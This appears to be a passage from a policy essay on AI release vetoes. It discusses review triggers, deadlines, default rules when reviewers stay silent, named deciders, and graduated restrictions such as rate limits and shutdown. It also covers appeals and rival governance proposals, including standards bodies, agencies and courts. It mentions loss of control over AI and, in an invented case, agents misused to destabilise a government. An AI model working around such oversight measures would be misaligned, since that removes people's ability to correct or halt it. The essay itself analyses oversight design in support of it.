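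Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), a proposal for government powers, focuses on a fairly short list of risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. It would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A veto with those limits would not have covered the Grok images, so someone else has to hold a veto over harms of that kind.

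The holder also needs a right to act. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) advises developers to agree on possible restrictions with their customers in advance, by contract. A compute provider can do the same with developers. Microsoft did not have to invent a rule for one customer, because its terms already banned mass surveillance.

When coverage fails, products launch without review. A veto holder can find these products by comparing a list of launches with a list of its own reviews. If the joint safety board had done this in 2022, Microsoft's trial of Bing in India would have appeared only on the first list.

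### What starts a review, and how soon

A veto holder should start a review when either a measurement passes a threshold, such as a score on a hacking test, or someone sends a credible warning. Thresholds work even if nobody dares to complain, but they miss dangers that nobody thought to measure. Warnings can reveal those dangers, though some will be false. Smith acknowledged that some of *The Guardian*'s sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy promise to customers. A provider that makes such a promise depends on outsiders to tell it about misuse, so it should publish an address for warnings and answer every one.

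Microsoft took nine days to announce a review and another 41 to act. Two deadlines would work better than one. Within a day or two, someone should decide whether the evidence is credible and whether waiting would make the harm impossible to undo. If both are true, a temporary measure can prevent irreversible changes during a fuller review lasting a few weeks. This would not have entirely solved Microsoft's problem, because stopping a customer from removing its own files based on one article would have been drastic and perhaps unlawful. Very short deadlines also do damage, as happened in June 2026, when Anthropic reportedly got 90 minutes.

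Warnings without a dated reply are an early sign of trouble, as are reviews that stay open for months.

### If nobody answers

Some reviewers will miss their deadlines, and the rules should say what happens then. In the invented case, a harmful system costs $90 million and a safe one brings $10 million. If silence means yes, the danger is that a harmful system goes out unchecked. If silence means no, users may lose a safe one. The better rule depends on how common harmful systems are:

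| Harmful systems per 100 proposals | Average loss if silence means yes | Average loss if silence means no |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.9 million | $9.9 million |
| 10 | $9 million | $9 million |
| 30 | $27 million | $7 million |

The last column assumes that a system is never released if the reviewer doesn't answer. If the reviewer is merely late, users lose only a few weeks of access, and treating silence as a "no" does much less harm. The right default also depends on whether anyone can undo the release. Silence can reasonably count as a "yes" for a model on the developer's own servers, which the developer can switch off later, but it should count as a "no" for a model whose weights anyone will be able to download.

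If silence means yes, an overworked reviewer may also be tempted to approve everything without reading it. If silence means no, the reviewer may be tempted to block a product without giving a reason. A large organisation can avoid both problems by sending unanswered requests to a named superior, who then has a few days to decide. Under either rule, reviewers who let most deadlines pass have in effect stopped reviewing.

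### A name on the decision

A committee is harder to bully or bribe than one person, and its members may know more together. But each member can shift responsibility to the others. The theorem on gap-free procedures is a reason to give one person the authority to decide either way, at least within a single organisation. A sensible compromise is for a committee to advise and one named person to sign the decision, explaining in writing whenever she departs from the advice. She needs a deputy for when she is away, and her pay should not depend on the customer's business.

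Anthropic's framework would make each developer name the officer primarily accountable for its safety rules. In an example by O'Brien and colleagues, the manager of a security team follows a plan written beforehand and takes an incident to the company's head of information security. In many real decisions, it is harder to tell who decided. Smith signed the message about the Israeli unit, but he called the decision "Microsoft's" and did not say who made it.

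The named person may also never refuse anything. Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of harmful systems and wrongly blocks 10% of safe ones. If one proposal in ten is harmful, she would refuse about 16% of them, and the chance that she would approve 20 in a row is only about 3%. Such a run suggests that she is not really checking. An innocent explanation is that developers know she is strict and fix or withdraw weak proposals before she sees them. In that case, her files should contain requests for more tests, conditions and withdrawn proposals. If they contain only approvals, her organisation could submit a system with a known fault and see whether she finds it.

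### Steps short of a full block

O'Brien and colleagues list five kinds of restriction that a developer can place on a model after its release:

- shutting out particular users or groups
- limiting how often people can use it
- removing or filtering some of its abilities
- forbidding some uses, such as high-stakes decisions
- shutting it down

An invented case illustrates the choice. A company raises the number of requests customers may send each hour. Customers use the extra capacity to run AI agents for long periods, and journalists discover that some of these agents are helping to destabilise a small country's government. The company brings back the old hourly limit for everyone except customers it had approved in advance, such as emergency services. It tells customers and government agencies what it has done, and lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the culprits and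 adding other protections.

Small steps need less evidence than a shutdown, so a veto holder can take them sooner. But a cloud company or an app store can rarely take such small steps. Apple could only refuse Grok's updates or remove the app, so it threatened removal to make xAI filter Grok's images. During that time, xAI announced limits on editing pictures of real people, restricted image editing to paying subscribers and blocked image generation in some places.

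Every intermediate step also gives the harm more time. Grok stayed in Apple's store throughout the exchanges, and when a store refuses an update, customers can normally still download the previous version. Apple could have suspended the app until xAI produced a version that passed. Its decision not to can be defended on the grounds that people could still have used Grok through a website, and that a company that has already lost its place in a store may have less reason to cooperate. With sexual images of children, though, the case for suspending first and negotiating afterwards is strong. In less urgent cases, a veto holder can start with a warning and move to limits on use, then restricted access, then suspension, with a date for each step.

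A veto holder that never follows through on its warnings is bluffing, and its customers will notice. Uneven treatment is another bad sign. *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Senator Wyden's office, contrasted the app stores' patience toward Grok with how quickly, after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security, they removed apps for lawfully reporting immigration enforcement.

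### Reasons on the record

Private pressure has some advantages. A developer may admit more if its answers stay confidential, and a public description of a weakness can help attackers. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes that auditors report confidentially and let a company respond before the report is final. But in Apple's case, secrecy kept the public from judging whether Apple had done enough and other developers from learning what it would accept.

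Microsoft's announcement was better in this respect. Smith named the rule, described the kind of evidence and its limits, and said which services had ended and which would continue. The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026 left Anthropic to guess what to fix. A veto holder can usually publish the rule and the conclusion immediately and withhold technical details until the developer fixes the fault.

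The internal record should include the date of each warning, the evidence, the estimated chance of harm, the alternatives considered and the name of whoever decided. The estimate will matter most if the block later proves wrongful. The holder should keep the same record for approvals, or it will have no record of why it approved a system that later hurt somebody.

### Appeals, and when a block ends

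A blocked developer should be able to appeal to someone who did not make the decision. Appeals take time, and a dangerous customer may use them to delay, so an urgent block should normally stay in force while a quick appeal runs. People at risk from a system also need a way to object, which most procedures don't provide. xAI could submit new versions to Apple until one passed, while the women in the images had to rely on senators and campaigners to object for them.

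A block can end on a fixed date or when the developer meets a condition. With a fixed date, the holder must justify any extension, but the developer can wait out the block without fixing the problem. A condition gives the developer a reason to fix it, but a vague one can keep a safe system off the market indefinitely. It makes sense to use both, by stating what the developer must show and setting a date for the holder to review the block. Under Anthropic's framework, a ban on new releases would last until the developer corrected the violation, while an emergency order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

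The condition for lifting a block should be testable. Apple approved Grok once it had "substantially improved", and journalists then got round the new safeguards. Smith's message included no condition for restoring the Israeli unit's services. Microsoft may have regarded the matter as closed, or it may not have decided. Before lifting a block, the holder should warn anyone who has been relying on it.

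### Who should hold the power over releases?

In the summer of 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies asked for outside control over their releases. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that officials had by then twice been forced to improvise regulation, over Anthropic's models and over GPT-5.6. ARI (2026), an American policy group, complained that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". The companies disagreed about who should hold that power instead.

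In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body like FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. AI companies would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts. Developers would at first voluntarily submit their most capable models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Under a milder proposal in a paper Google published a month earlier, a developer would attest to a similar body, before releasing a substantially new model, that it had followed its own published safety rules.

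In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei preferred a system like the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. Outside experts would test the models, and the government could block or reverse a release, but only because of the four risks in Anthropic's framework.

In October Anthropic suggested a third arrangement to California's governor, Gavin Newsom. Independent evaluators would report to the state's attorney general, who could ask a court to pause a model that posed a near-term risk of catastrophe, according to *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky* (Stanciuc, 2026). The court's order could stop the model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it. OpenAI also wrote to Newsom and supported shutdown controls and auditors inside companies, but not court orders.

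| Proposal | Who can say no | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, once a pass is compulsory | Release at first, no release later |
| Google's version | Nobody, at the moment of release | Release, on the developer's word |
| Amodei's agency | The government, after outside testing | Release, if the agency has to prove a violation |
| Anthropic's plan for California | A court, at the attorney general's request | Release |

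Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, offer a way to compare overseers. They argue that overseers must be independent, apply standards that the company cannot change for its own convenience, and publish their decisions and reasons. They also want funding that nobody can take back and members whom nobody can remove without cause. Yoshino and Lemos belong to the Oversight Board, which Meta launched to review its decisions about what people may post on its platforms, so they are likely to view it favorably. But the Board has made more than 200 decisions that bound Meta and more than 300 recommendations, of which Meta adopted about 75% at least in part, by the Board's count. However, leaving up or taking down a post costs Meta little, and no AI company has yet had to obey a similar body's decision about a model worth billions.

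Hassabis's proposed body is weakest on independence, since it would depend on money from the companies it tested. A compulsory levy would protect its independence better than voluntary contributions. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, also objects that if compliance is voluntary, the outcome is "only a suggestion, not a standard" (TechCentral). A voluntary body would have no veto over Meta. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects review before release and thinks that even a month's delay could make the United States lose its lead.

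A federal agency would be independent of the companies but perhaps not of the president. The Cato Institute fears that a president could use a loosely defined power to punish a company whose models he considered "too woke", and points out that a company cannot easily challenge reasons it has never seen. Anthropic's framework answers much of this. The agency could not act on its own opinion of a model's risk. It would have to show one of four violations:

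- The developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards on.

One option in the framework goes further and makes the agency sue for every remedy, which brings it close to the plan for California.

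David Sacks, the former White House adviser, made the opposite complaint. He called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicted long queues for approval and a handicap against China, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Queues are a real danger wherever developers must wait for approval, so his objection is stronger against the later stage of Hassabis's plan than against an agency that must prove a violation.

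A court is the most independent of the three, and judges normally have to give reasons. But judges know little about AI, and the attorney general would have to learn of a danger early enough to act. An order that came a day after release would be nearly useless for a model with downloadable weights, so the plan would need to require developers to give notice before a release.

The best arrangement would probably combine the proposals. A technical body that companies must pay for could run the tests and publish the results. An agency could order a short pause on stated grounds, and the pause would lapse unless a court extended it. After the June shutdown, Anthropic has an obvious interest in such limits, but they would also protect its competitors and their customers.

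As TechCentral pointed out, none of these plans would by itself remove the export-control power that the government used in June. The R Street Institute, a think tank, called that power "a standing policy tool" that officials could use against any company that became inconvenient. Unless Congress restricts that power, a new body would be one more veto holder and would lead to more wrongful blocks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not waited for Congress. OpenAI said in September that the three were working on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Later that month Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, gave the body's planned name and confirmed that it would be modeled on FINRA.

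### A checklist for the veto holder

1. List the decisions that need your consent, including trials and updates, and make sure the contract or the law lets you refuse.
2. Say what starts a review, give outsiders an address for warnings, and set one deadline for a first look and another for a decision.
3. Decide what silence means. If nobody can undo the release, it should mean no.
4. Name the person who decides, and a deputy.
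5. Choose the smallest step that would control the harm, and set a date for the next one.
6. Write down the evidence, the rule and the estimated chance of harm, for approvals as well as refusals, and publish what you safely can.
7. Let someone else hear appeals, including appeals from people at risk.
8. State what would end the block and when you will look at it again.
9. Once a year, look for launches you never reviewed, warnings you never answered and long runs of approvals.
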